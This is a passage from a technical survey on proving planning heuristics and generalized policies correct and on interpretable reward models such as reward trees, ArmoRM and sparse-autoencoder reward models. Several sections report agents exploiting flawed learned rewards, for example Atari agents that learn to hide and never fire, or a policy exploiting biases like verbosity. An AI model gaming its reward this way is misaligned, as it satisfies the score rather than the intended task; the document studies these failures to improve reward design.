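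With k = 3, this last step fails on larger maps. Visiting an adjacent place when the next unvisited one is 5 steps away changes the heuristic by −3 + 4 = +1. Greedy search only gets stuck if the other moves are no better, and a corridor of six places in a row is enough for that. Suppose the robot starts at place 5:

| Robot at | Unvisited places | Distance to nearest | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
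| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 1 | 13 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 6 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1, 6 | 1 | 7 |

Greedy search first moves to place 4 because place 6 would give a value of 14. From place 2, moving on to place 1 leaves only place 6 unvisited, five steps away, for a value of 3 + 5 = 8. Turning back to place 3 leaves two places unvisited, the nearer one two steps away, for a value of 6 + 2 = 8. Both values are higher than 7, so the search stops at place 2 with two places unvisited.

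Setting k to 5 fixes the heuristic on this corridor, but it fails again on a longer one. Training on small maps doesn't reveal this failure, because a heuristic with k = 3 satisfies every constraint on a map of diameter 3. This is why the learned VisitAll heuristic works only up to a certain diameter, which Francès and colleagues found to be the largest in its training instances. Trying to write the proof does reveal the problem, because the bound on the distance depends on the diameter. It also points to a fix, which is to replace k with the number of places on the map. The diameter of a connected map is always smaller than that number, so the same proof then covers every map.

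### A gap in a hand proof

Proofs written by hand go case by case and get long. For Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages between cities, Francès and colleagues sort the packages into 12 categories and check 12 cases. Their technical report contains such proofs for five heuristics that they wrote themselves.

The proof for Gripper has a gap. The domain here allows any number of robots, and the hand-written heuristic is

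$$h = 8\,b_{\text{other}} + 4\,b_{\text{carried}} - 2\,b_{\text{carried in target}} - r$$

where the three b terms count balls outside the target room, balls that robots carry, and carried balls that are already in the target room. The last term, r, counts robots that stand in a room that contains balls and is not the target. According to the proof, picking up the last ball in a room lowers r by at most 1. In fact every robot in that room stops counting once the room is empty.

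Suppose five empty-handed robots stand in a room with the last undelivered ball. The heuristic is 8 − 5 = 3. It rises to 4 if a robot picks up the ball, and to 8 − 4 = 4 if a robot leaves. No other kind of move exists, so greedy search is stuck even though the solution is obvious. The proof does hold if at most three robots share a room. The learned Gripper heuristic is a different formula, so this counterexample doesn't refute it, but it is a good reason to have a computer check such arguments.

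### Closed, safe and acyclic policies

Under Bonet and Geffner's criterion, a policy made of rules solves a class of instances if and only if it has these three properties in every instance.

- *Closed*: in every alive state that the policy can reach, it permits at least one move.
- *Safe*: it never reaches a dead end.
- *Acyclic*: it permits no infinite run.

A policy that is closed, safe and acyclic always reaches a goal. Every run ends because the policy is acyclic. The final state can't be a dead end because the policy is safe, and it can't be alive because a closed policy would permit another move, so it must be a goal. Conversely, a policy that lacks one of these properties has a run that stops before reaching a goal, enters a dead end or goes on forever.

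Acyclicity is usually the hardest of the three to establish because it concerns whole runs rather than single moves. Francès and colleagues prove it by finding a measure that falls with every permitted move. For clearing a block, the measure is the pair (n, H), compared by n first and by H only when n is tied. Lifting a block from above A lowers n, so the pair falls even though H rises. Putting the block down leaves n unchanged and lowers H, so the pair falls again. This is the same argument as for V = 2n + H, but it doesn't require choosing a weight.

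For Gripper, the measure has four parts: the number of balls in the starting room, the number the robot holds there, the number it holds in the target room, and whether it is in the target room. The policy refers only to the last. A person came up with the other three, which a computer would have to find by search.

### Termination from the rules alone

Sometimes the form of the rules is enough to rule out infinite runs. In any one instance, a numerical feature lies between zero and some maximum, so it cannot fall infinitely often without also rising infinitely often, and vice versa. A policy is *structurally terminating* if this fact alone rules out every infinite run. Such a policy is acyclic in every instance, whatever its features mean.

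SIEVE, an algorithm that Siddharth Srivastava and colleagues introduced in 2011, tests for this property:

1. Draw a graph with one node for each combination of features being zero or positive, and an arrow for each change that a rule permits.
2. Find the parts of the graph where a run could go round in a loop.
3. Within such a part, look for a feature that some arrows lower and no arrow raises. A run can use the lowering arrows only finitely often, so delete them.
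4. Repeat until no loops remain, in which case the policy terminates, or until there is nothing left to delete.

The policy for clearing a block has one loop, in which the robot lifts a block from above A, puts it down elsewhere, and lifts the next. Lifting lowers n, and no arrow in the loop raises it, so SIEVE deletes the lifting arrow and the loop disappears. Bonet and Geffner also describe a flawed version, in which the rule for putting a block down allows n to change in any way. An arrow in the loop may now raise n, so SIEVE cannot delete anything and the loop remains. This result is correct, because the robot could keep lifting a block and putting it back on the same tower forever.

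With n features, the graph can have up to 2ⁿ nodes, and the running time grows with the number of nodes. The largest policy that Bonet and Geffner learned has 15 features, so its graph can have up to 32,768 nodes. A computer can easily check one finished policy of that size, but a learning program needs a test it can run while still choosing features from a pool of a hundred thousand.

Bonet and Geffner meet this need by building chains of arguments into feature selection, and they call the resulting policies *stratified*. A feature is *monotone* if no rule raises it or no rule lowers it. In a stratified policy, every rule changes at least one feature, and the features can be arranged in layers. Those in the bottom layer are monotone. Each feature in a higher layer is monotone as long as some lower-layer feature stays the same, with separate checks for when that lower feature is zero and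 when it is positive.

The 2021 Gripper policy is stratified. It moves balls from room A to room B using three features: the number of balls not yet in B, the number the robot is carrying, and whether the robot is in B.

| Situation | Move | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| In A, carrying nothing | Pick up a ball | Carried balls rise |
| In A, carrying a ball | Go to B | Location changes to B |
| In B, carrying a ball | Drop it | Carried balls and undelivered balls fall |
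| In B, carrying nothing | Go to A | Location changes to A |

No rule raises the number of undelivered balls, so that feature forms the bottom layer. While it stays the same, only the rule for picking up changes the number of carried balls, and that rule raises it. The robot's location is in the top layer. The robot can only go from B to A while it carries nothing, and only from A to B while it carries something.

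The features must therefore stop changing, layer by layer, and since every rule changes at least one feature, every run must end. This argument leads to the same conclusion as the four-part measure, and a program can find it by sorting the features into layers.

In the general version, a feature may depend on up to k lower features at once. The check's running time grows exponentially with k, but only polynomially with the number of features and rules. Bonet and Geffner's learner uses k = 1. The check can reject acyclic policies, and some structurally terminating policies are not stratified for any k.

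Other policies terminate because of properties of the domain that aren't in their rules. The 2021 policy for Spanner allows the agent to leave an empty location even if no feature changes. This is harmless because the agent can only move one way along the corridor and must eventually reach its end. Francès and colleagues note that the policy depends on the available actions. If the domain had an action for doing nothing, the same rule would let the agent do nothing forever.

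### What each method guarantees

The learning methods differ in which properties hold automatically:

| Method | Guaranteed on every instance | Established on training instances | Left for a separate proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted heuristics (2019) | None | Descending, dead-end avoiding | Both |
| Rules from Max-SAT (2021) | None | Closed, safe, acyclic | All three |
| Rules from hitting sets (2025) | Acyclic | Closed, safe | Closed, safe |

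In Bonet and Geffner's 2025 method, the safety check depends on the planner, because the program treats a state as a dead end whenever the planner fails to find a plan from it.

Their tests on larger instances suggest that the remaining gap matters in practice. When a policy permitted no single move, the test program searched for a short sequence of moves to a state that the rules would accept. Four of the 14 policies needed such searches: the one for Blocksworld, the one for Childsnack and two for sliding-tile puzzles. The puzzle policies were learned on three-by-three boards and needed the search on some boards of four by four or larger. All four policies are guaranteed to be acyclic and had passed the checks on their training instances, but they were no longer closed on the larger instances.

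The results for all 34 domains were as follows:

| Outcome | Domains |
|---|---|
| Solved from the first plan alone | Clearing a block, Delivery with one package, Gripper, Reward, VisitAll |
| Solved from the first plan, with extra good or bad moves | Childsnack, Spanner with one nut, Logistics with one truck, Barman with one cocktail and one shot |
| Solved from a single plan, but not the first one tried | Putting one block on another, Spanner, Delivery, Ferry, Miconic |
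| Solved with the strategy that can combine several plans | Two sliding-tile puzzles with one target tile, Blocksworld with a gripper, small Sokoban, Logistics with one package, Zenotravel with one plane |
| Unsolved because a good move changed no feature | Rovers, Tidybot, TPP, sliding tiles with two target tiles, Hiking, Depot, Barman with one cocktail, Tetris, Driverlog, Zenotravel with one person, Logistics |
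| Unsolved after 12 hours | Freecell, Satellite, Blocksworld without a gripper |

The method solved some versions of several domains but not others. It solved Logistics with a single truck or a single package, but not the full domain, and it solved the sliding-tile puzzle for one target tile but not for two. We can therefore conclude little about a full domain from a proof about a simplified version.

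### Actions with uncertain outcomes

These proofs assume that each action has one known result. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (Hofmann and Geffner, 2024) extends the approach to actions with several possible results. The policy must reach the goal under a fairness assumption, meaning that if the agent takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each possible result occurs infinitely often.

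The policy must still avoid dead ends and permit an action in every alive state, but the measure of progress now needs to fall for only one of the possible results of each action. In the Acrobatics domain, for example, an acrobat has to reach the far end of a beam and may fall off at any step. Under the learned policy, she moves closer to the end while she is on the beam, and goes back to the ladder and climbs up again after a fall. Jumping would skip a segment but could break her leg, so the policy also forbids any action that could leave her on the ground with a broken leg. Walking always has a possible result that brings her closer to the end, so under the fairness assumption she eventually gets there, however long the beam is.

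The learned policies solved every test problem in 7 of 12 domains, and in 9 when the constraints applied to moves instead of states. Hofmann and Geffner prove by hand that the policies for Acrobatics and two other domains are correct on all solvable instances, but they state that the learning method itself does not guarantee correctness.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In 2019, Francès and colleagues named automatic proof from the domain model as an important next step. Software can now do this, but it proves the correctness of programs written by language models, not of weighted sums or rules over learned features.

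Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, use Lean, a programming language in which one can also state and prove theorems. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks every proof. Their method works in four steps:

1. A converter translates the domain's predicates and actions into Lean. Objects become numbers, and predicates become functions that return true or false.
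2. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes a program that takes any instance and returns a complete plan.
3. The language model writes a proof of a fixed theorem: for every valid instance, each action in the plan is possible when its turn comes, and the final state satisfies the goal.
4. The kernel accepts or rejects the proof.

The method produced a program with a valid proof in 12 of 13 benchmark domains. Earlier automatic proofs had covered only simple cases, such as clearing one block, the standard Gripper domain and Logistics with one vehicle. Nobody has to trust the language model, because the kernel rejects incorrect proofs.

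A person has to supply a definition of "valid instance", along with facts that remain true in every reachable state. In Spanner, for example, the locations form a one-way path, and all usable spanners lie between the start and the gate. The standard planning language cannot express such conditions, so they usually exist only in the code that generates the test problems. If the definition admits an unsolvable instance, the theorem is false and no proof exists, and if no instance satisfies the definition, the theorem is true but useless.

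*LeanPlan* (2026) comes closer to value functions. It has a language model write a heuristic for a domain and a Lean proof that the heuristic is *admissible*, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost. Certain search algorithms guarantee a shortest plan only if the heuristic is admissible. The language model may choose its own assumptions about the domain, but all training tasks must satisfy them, so the assumptions cannot be contradictory. They form a certificate, and the guarantee covers a new task only if the task passes the certificate's checks.

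A proof that a heuristic is admissible does not show that a greedy policy will reach the goal, because an admissible heuristic may not be descending. For example, a heuristic that is zero everywhere is admissible but gives greedy search no guidance. In the block-clearing task, 5n + 3H is descending but not admissible, because it gives 5 for a single block that takes two moves to clear. V = 2n + H is both admissible and descending.

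For heuristics and policies built from learned features, only termination can be proved automatically, using SIEVE or stratification. Stein and colleagues still describe full correctness proofs for such policies as manual. The four-row table for V = 2n + H looks easy to check for a system that can already prove whole planning programs correct, so these proofs may well be automated soon.

### What every proof takes for granted

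All these proofs, by hand or by machine, concern a symbolic model of the task. The proof for V = 2n + H assumes that the table always has room for another block, which is true by definition in the Blocks domain, but a real table has limited space. The proof also assumes that a lift removes exactly one block and disturbs nothing else. Hofmann and Geffner can allow for a gripper that sometimes drops things, but only if the model includes this as a possible result.

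The features also need a correct description of the state. In the formal problem, n is computed from given facts such as "D is on C". A robot has to get those facts from a camera, and if it misses a block, it may conclude that A is clear when it isn't. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to what the robot is doing.

Finally, the proof takes the goal as given. The policy for clearing A may put a block on any other tower, including one that someone else is trying to take apart. This counts as progress under V because the goal involves only block A and the gripper.

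## Reward functions built from features named in advance

The planning proofs start from a written goal. But nobody has an exact description of a smooth landing or a good answer, so a program has to learn the reward function from people's judgements. People can still name the features the reward may depend on, such as altitude or honesty, and the program learns how to combine them into a score.

A weighted sum of features can express a rule like "below the safe altitude, nothing else matters" only if that condition is already one of the features, whereas a decision tree can learn the condition.

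### From comparisons to a tree

A reward tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on named features, such as "speed ≥ 20". Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which holds one number, the reward. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learn such trees from judgements about which of two trajectories, or recorded runs, is better. Their method works as follows:

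1. Find a score g for each trajectory that fits the comparisons. They use Thurstone's model, a relative of Bradley–Terry with a normal curve in place of the logistic one.
2. Divide each score equally among the trajectory's T timesteps, because a comparison doesn't reveal which moments mattered.
3. Set each leaf's reward to the average of these per-step scores over all the timesteps that fall in the leaf.
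4. Grow the tree by repeatedly choosing the split that most reduces the spread of per-step scores within leaves. Then prune it, trading errors on the comparisons against the number of leaves.

If trajectory i spends n_i timesteps in a leaf, the leaf's reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i n_i\, g_i / T_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Suppose a person compares three drives of ten timesteps each, and prefers C to B and B to A:

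| Drive | Timesteps below 20 m/s | Timesteps at 20 m/s or more | Score | Score per timestep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 10 | 1 |

Splitting at 20 m/s gives the slow leaf a reward of (8 × 0 + 5 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 15 = 0.3 and the fast leaf a reward of 0.7. The sum of squared deviations within leaves falls from 5 to 3.8. Under this tree, the drives have total rewards of 3.8, 5 and 6.2, which is the right order.

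Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, crossing a maze with lava to reach food, and driving a robot car to a goal. Each tree used 600 to 620 comparisons, about an hour of human time. When a program made the comparisons using the true reward, the resulting agents matched agents trained directly on that reward in the pendulum and car tasks and did slightly worse in the other two. When 62 people compared the same recordings, the pendulum and spacecraft agents still did well, but the maze and car agents failed.

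### Trees against neural rewards

Those experiments had no neural reward as a baseline. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) added one in a flight simulator. The three tasks were to follow another jet in formation, to chase one that turns at random, and to land. For each task, a program made 1,000 comparisons using a hand-written reward. Engineers helped choose the 30 features available to the tree. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a later account of the same experiments, lists them.

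Bewley and colleagues also changed the splitting rule so that each split removes as many wrongly predicted comparisons as possible. In the driving example, an unsplit tree gives all three drives the same total, so it predicts every comparison wrongly. Splitting at 20 m/s corrects them all.

Bewley and colleagues report regret, measured against an agent trained on the true reward, as a fraction of the regret of a random policy. With neural rewards, the median over ten repeats was within 0.03 of zero on every task. With trees it was 0.12 for following, 0.04 for chasing and 0.05 for landing, and trees grown with the older splitting rule had medians of 0.28, 0.13 and 0.06. The gap between trees and neural rewards was widest for following, where the true reward is a weighted sum, which a tree can only approximate in steps. They suspect that the gap narrows as the true reward becomes less linear,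 but three tasks are too few to tell.

On two of the tasks, following and landing, the trees predicted the comparisons more accurately than the neural networks did, but led to worse policies. The reward that predicts comparisons more accurately therefore does not always train the better agent, even when the comparisons contain no mistakes.

The trees had about 20 leaves, few enough to read. In the chase task, the true reward favours a distance of 20 from the other jet and heavily penalises an altitude below 50. The best tree had 17 leaves and included the altitude limit, and its agent broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. A reader can also trace the low reward for flying below 50 to the data behind it. The leaf holds 30 timesteps from four trajectories, which lost all 49 comparisons with trajectories that visited the neighbouring leaf instead. However, the smallest distance in any of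 the tree's rules is 43.3, so no rule on that feature separates the ideal distance of 20 from a near collision.

### Leaves without an outer edge

The driving tree also has a subtler fault, because it assigns rewards to speeds far from its training data. Suppose none of the three drives went above 25 m/s. The fast leaf covers every speed from 20 upwards, so the tree gives 0.7 for driving at 60 m/s, where the true reward might be −10. The nearest training data determine the reward there, however far away they are. Since the tree gives 25 and 60 m/s the same reward, an agent has no reason to slow down. A weighted sum that favours speed would be worse, since it would give 60 m/s a higher reward than 25.

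The rule "speed ≥ 20: reward 0.7" is readable, and someone thinking of ordinary speeds might approve it. To catch the error, a reader also needs to know the range and number of training timesteps in the leaf. In the chase tree, for example, the leaf for distances above 73 contains only one timestep. That timestep came from the eighth-best flight in the dataset, so the leaf got credit for a position far from the ideal.

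A leaf also covers every value of any feature its rules don't test. In a spacecraft experiment with one human judge, Bewley and Lecue's first tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any vertical speed, so the agent came down fast and crashed. For a second run, they spread the same number of comparisons over more of the agent's training so the judge could react to such behaviour. The new tree penalised descending faster than 0.55, and the agent landed softly.

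### Trees with soft splits

Small changes to a threshold usually leave every prediction unchanged, so gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, cannot fit an ordinary tree. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replace each hard test with a probability of going left:

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(w \cdot x + b)\big)$$

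Here x is the list of inputs, w and b are learned, and a larger β makes the test sharper. The reward is the average of the leaf values, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf, so the whole tree can be trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. After training, one can keep the average or use only the most probable leaf, which gives each reward a single path to read.

They first tried the method on CartPole, in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. The true reward is 1 per timestep if the pole is within 12° of vertical and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre, so the maximum over 200 timesteps is 200. The comparisons came from random behaviour, in which the pole usually falls long before the cart reaches the limit. Kalra and Brown then tested agents from the usual starting point and from the edge of the permitted track:

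| Start | Tree, averaged | Tree, single leaf | Neural network | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| At the edge | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 | 172.0 |

Both kinds of learned reward fail at the edge. Because the tree has only three tests and two inputs, plotting each test as a map shows that it depends mostly on the angle and has no boundary at position 2.4. A reader can spot this fault before anyone trains an agent, but only if they know that position should matter.

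CartPole was the only one of Kalra and Brown's environments with named inputs. The others use pixels, so people have to work out what each test in the tree measures by looking at the images it separates. This was feasible in a grid of handwritten digits from 0 to 3, where each digit's value is its reward. The tree's averaged reward led to 98.1% of the best possible return, compared with 99.5% for a neural network. With all ten digits, the figures were 97.3% and 97.7%, but the tree was deeper and they found it hard to interpret.

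On two Atari games, the trees did clearly worse. The best tree variant averaged 29.3 points in Breakout and 94.9 in Beam Rider, compared with 48.9 and 254.9 for the neural reward, over ten runs with the best and worst quarter left out. The Beam Rider tree did expose a mistake, a reward of zero for the yellow screen flash that appears both when an enemy ship explodes and when the player loses a life. Agents trained on either kind of reward learned to hide at one side of the screen and never fire.

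### One score per attribute

For language models, the named features are qualities of a response, such as helpfulness or safety, and a neural network has to estimate them from the text. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM with 19 such scores. A linear layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter language model learned to predict ratings from eight datasets. A second network, the *gate*, reads the prompt x and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The reward is

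$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big)$$

where r_i is the score for attribute i and g_i its weight. The gate lets priorities depend on the prompt. Suppose there are only two attributes, and a response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. Leaving out the verbosity term, a maths prompt with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives a reward of 0.83. A prompt about weapons with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.34.

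Wang and colleagues added the subtracted term because most of the scores rose with verbosity. They chose each λ so that the corrected score has zero rank correlation with verbosity on one reference dataset. The correlation can return on other data, and a policy may exploit another bias once this one is removed.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 in 2024 on RewardBench, a test set of response pairs. The ordinary reward model that supplied its frozen network scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. On the difficult chat questions, ArmoRM scored 76.8 and the ordinary model scored 65.1. But ArmoRM also had extra ratings and preference data, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from the attributes.

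A person can print the 19 scores and weights for any response, but the computation behind them is still opaque. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, ranked ArmoRM's internal components by importance in two ways. One measures how much each component adds directly to the final score. The other swaps the component's activity between the better and the worse response and measures how the score changes. Over about 695 pairs, the mean rank correlation between the two was −0.027, so a component's direct contribution barely predicts its effect. By default, Nadaf's software averages the 19 attribute directions and ignores the gate, so this tested an approximation to ArmoRM.

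### Choosing which concept labels to buy

Collecting attribute ratings takes a lot of work because each response needs one for every attribute. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) try to use fewer in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*. They use a *concept bottleneck* model, in which a network first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its output from those predictions alone. Their model predicts ten concepts, including honesty, coherence and readability, and multiplies the predictions by weights that depend on the prompt. A concept label records which of two responses is better on one concept, so fully labelling 1,000 pairs would take 10,000 judgements.

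The model therefore chooses which labels to request. The most successful rule picks the label with the highest *expected information gain*:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{prediction})$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the averages run over several plausible versions of the model. Suppose one version gives a 90% chance that response A is the more honest, and another gives 10%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each version alone has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The label is worth 0.53 bits because it would settle a disagreement. If both versions say 50%, the gain is zero, and the question may simply be a toss-up. (Laguna and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which would select the least useful labels and is presumably a slip.)

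In their experiments on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from 17 language models, this rule raised concept accuracy faster than choosing labels at random. Choosing the labels with the most uncertain predictions made little difference. Accuracy on overall preferences was about the same under every rule, so more accurate concepts did not make the reward a better predictor. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels in place of people, and the reported accuracies are all for UltraFeedback, so the results don't show how much human labour the method would save or how accurate the concepts would be on other kinds of text.

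### Rubrics scored by a judge

People can also write the features as a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points attached, and have a language model score each response. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might award 5 points for advising emergency care and 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and deduct 4 for suggesting a dose without knowing the patient's age. A response that only advises emergency care and suggests a dose without knowing the age gets 1 point.

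A rubric's total score is a weighted sum whose weights a person chose, so it needs no preference data. A rubric written for a single prompt can have much more concrete criteria than "helpfulness", but someone has to write one for each prompt. General rubrics take less work. UltraFeedback, for example, uses written five-level scales for qualities such as truthfulness and honesty. Wang and colleagues point out that converting such ratings into preferences loses information, because a pair rated 1 and 5 then looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3.

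When a neural network scores answers against a rubric, people can read the criteria but not how the network applies them. When Wang and colleagues compared reward models in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.2 on RewardBench as a judge, below ArmoRM. Newer judges are probably better, but a policy trained on a rubric still learns to do whatever the judge scores highly, and it gets no reward for qualities the rubric leaves out.

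### Scores that carry more than their name

In *concept leakage*, a concept score carries information about something other than the concept it is named after. Laguna and colleagues train their model on concept labels and overall preferences at the same time, which makes leakage possible. A concept label specifies only which response should score higher, so the size of the difference can encode something else that helps predict preferences, such as response length.

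For example, suppose response A is more honest than B, but B is more readable by 1 point, and both concepts have a weight of 1. If A is short, the model scores it 0.2 higher than B on honesty, and B wins by 0.8. If A is long, the model scores it 2 higher, and A wins by 1. The model correctly ranks A as more honest both times, so its honesty accuracy is 100%, but A's length decides which response wins. A better test is to pad a response with harmless filler and check whether its honesty score changes.

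ArmoRM's training blocks this route because Wang and colleagues freeze the attribute scores before they train the gate on preferences. But the frozen language model underneath was already trained as a reward model, so its hidden activations may reflect general approval as much as any one attribute. Laguna and colleagues raised this concern and chose a language model released before UltraFeedback to avoid it. When they tried models that had probably seen the dataset, the concepts were strongly correlated and concept labels brought no improvement.

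### Features that always occur together

Even a perfectly measured feature can get the wrong weight. Suppose that in a self-driving car's training data, people and dogs only ever appear together. If φ₁ indicates a person in the road and φ₂ a dog, the two are equal in every training state, so

$$w_1\varphi_1 + w_2\varphi_2 = (w_1 + w_2)\,\varphi_1$$

When two features always appear together in the data, the data determine only the sum of their weights. If driving on should have a reward of −10 when a dog and the other feature are both present, a weight of 0 for the dog and −10 for the other feature fits as well as −5 for each. But with a weight of 0 for the dog, there is no penalty for hitting a dog that is alone.

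This is one reason Bewley and Lecue's robot car failed with human comparisons. The car always started facing right, so it reached its goal most often by driving straight ahead. The tree penalised leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and gave some reward for facing away from the goal. In some runs the car drove straight on although the goal was behind it.

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (2023), increased the number of ranked trajectories from the same source up to 2,048 and found no improvement beyond 128 for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural ones. They instead ask a person to check explanations of the learned reward. The program takes a state from the training data and uses the gradient to show how strongly each feature affects the reward there. If the person rejects this explanation, the program shows one from another reward function that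 also fits the data, and the person picks the better of the two. The program then favours reward functions whose explanations resemble the chosen one.

For a linear reward, the gradient is the list of weights, so the tester is in effect choosing between two sets of weights. If the explanations were random, each choice would rule out half of the remaining reward functions on average, and seven choices would rule out 99%. Real explanations are not random, and accuracy in the experiments did not level off until about 64 choices for linear rewards and 256 for neural ones.

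The test environments differed from the training ones, for example in where the dangers were. These are the average true rewards that the agents earned there:

| Domain | Ranked trajectories only | With ranked explanations | True reward known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld: avoid water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk: stop for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand: avoid lava, absent from training | −7.72 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
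| AVNav: choose safe, comfortable roads | −6.20 | −4.41 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush: collect coins, avoid enemies | 0.00 | 29.11 | 29.34 |

Explanations in the form of *saliency maps*, which show only the size of each effect, made the DogWalk result much worse (−15.6) because they do not show whether the reward treats a dog as good or bad. The averages cover 60 random seeds, so the tester was presumably a program that knew the true reward, and people may choose less reliably.

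The remedy also depends on the list of features. It worked in LavaLand because "lava" was on the list, so its weight appeared in the explanations even though no training state contained lava. If nobody had named lava as a feature, the tester would have had no weight to correct.

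## Reward features extracted from trained models

A trained reward model may respond to properties that nobody named as features, such as bold type or a confident tone. To find these properties, some researchers break the model's internal representations into parts and then work out what each part responds to. Others treat the model as a black box and search for a written description that predicts its choices. In both cases, researchers describe a feature only after the model has learned it, so the description is a hypothesis that may be wrong.

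### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a list of a few thousand numbers, its *activations*. Reading these one at a time rarely helps, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes the usual explanation, *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has numbers by giving each feature a direction, which is a particular combination of the numbers.

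A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder converts the activations x into a much longer list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds x from z:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. A feature with a non-zero strength is active, or *fires*. Training adjusts the two matrices and b to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Some versions replace TopK with a penalty on the total strength of the features. Training uses no labels for what the features should mean. Limiting the autoencoder to a few features for each text is meant to produce directions that each stand for one thing.

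Suppose, for example, that the activation x is two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let b be zero and K be 1, and let the encoder measure how far x points in each direction. For x = (3, 4), the strengths are 3, 4 and 5. The encoder keeps only the largest, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exactly x. For x = (3, 3), the strengths are 3, 3 and 4.2, and the decoder returns 4.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.52, 3.36), a squared error of 0.36. Two numbers can therefore represent three features, but the reconstruction is inexact when the active features don't fit the activation.

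### A reward model built on sparse features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put an autoencoder inside a reward model, which they call SARM. They build it in three steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on activations from halfway up a Llama 3 language model, using 50 million text sequences. It sees only the last token of each sentence, because they want features of whole sentences and not of single words.
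2. Remove every layer above the midpoint, keep the encoder, and attach a linear head to its output.
3. Train the head and the remaining layers on 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, while the encoder stays fixed.

The reward is then a weighted sum of the feature strengths at the last token of the response:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

The version of SARM built from a 3-billion-parameter model activates at most 144 of its 49,152 features for any response, so a person can list every term that contributes to a score. In an ordinary reward model, nearly every number in the hidden state contributes to every score.

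To describe the features, Zhang and colleagues ran the finished model on RM-Bench, a set of test questions with answers in different styles. They collected the texts that activated each feature and asked GPT-4o what the texts had in common. Four of the features they present are these:

| Feature | Description | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
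| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |

The signs are what we would hope for, but some of the example texts fit their descriptions poorly. One of the three examples for "ethical considerations" is a routine offer to answer more questions. The examples for "derogatory and offensive" include advice to live frugally and use aliases. The same sentence about reusable code appears under both feature 58353 and feature 5500, which is described as "general advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training does not guarantee that features match human concepts.

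The third step adds another difficulty because the layers below the encoder keep changing after the encoder is fixed, so they can learn to activate a feature for anything that helps predict preferences. This kind of leakage, which can also affect named concepts, may partly explain why SARM predicts preferences so well. *SparseRM* (2025) reports that feeding feature strengths directly to a reward head gave limited performance, because a few non-zero numbers carry too little information about the preference.

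On RewardBench 2, an updated version of RewardBench, the largest SARM scored higher than every model that Zhang and colleagues compared it with:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SARM, from an 8-billion-parameter model | 4.3 | 73.6 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | not public | 72.3 |
| Skywork-Llama | 7.5 | 71.8 |
| SARM with a random encoder in place of the trained one | 4.3 | 68.4 |
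| ArmoRM | 7.5 | 66.5 |
| SARM, from a 3-billion-parameter model | 2.0 | 62.5 |

Training the encoder first adds 5.2 points. But the version with a random encoder, whose features nobody claims are readable, still beat ArmoRM, which uses 19 named attributes, so a good benchmark score is not evidence that features mean what their descriptions suggest.

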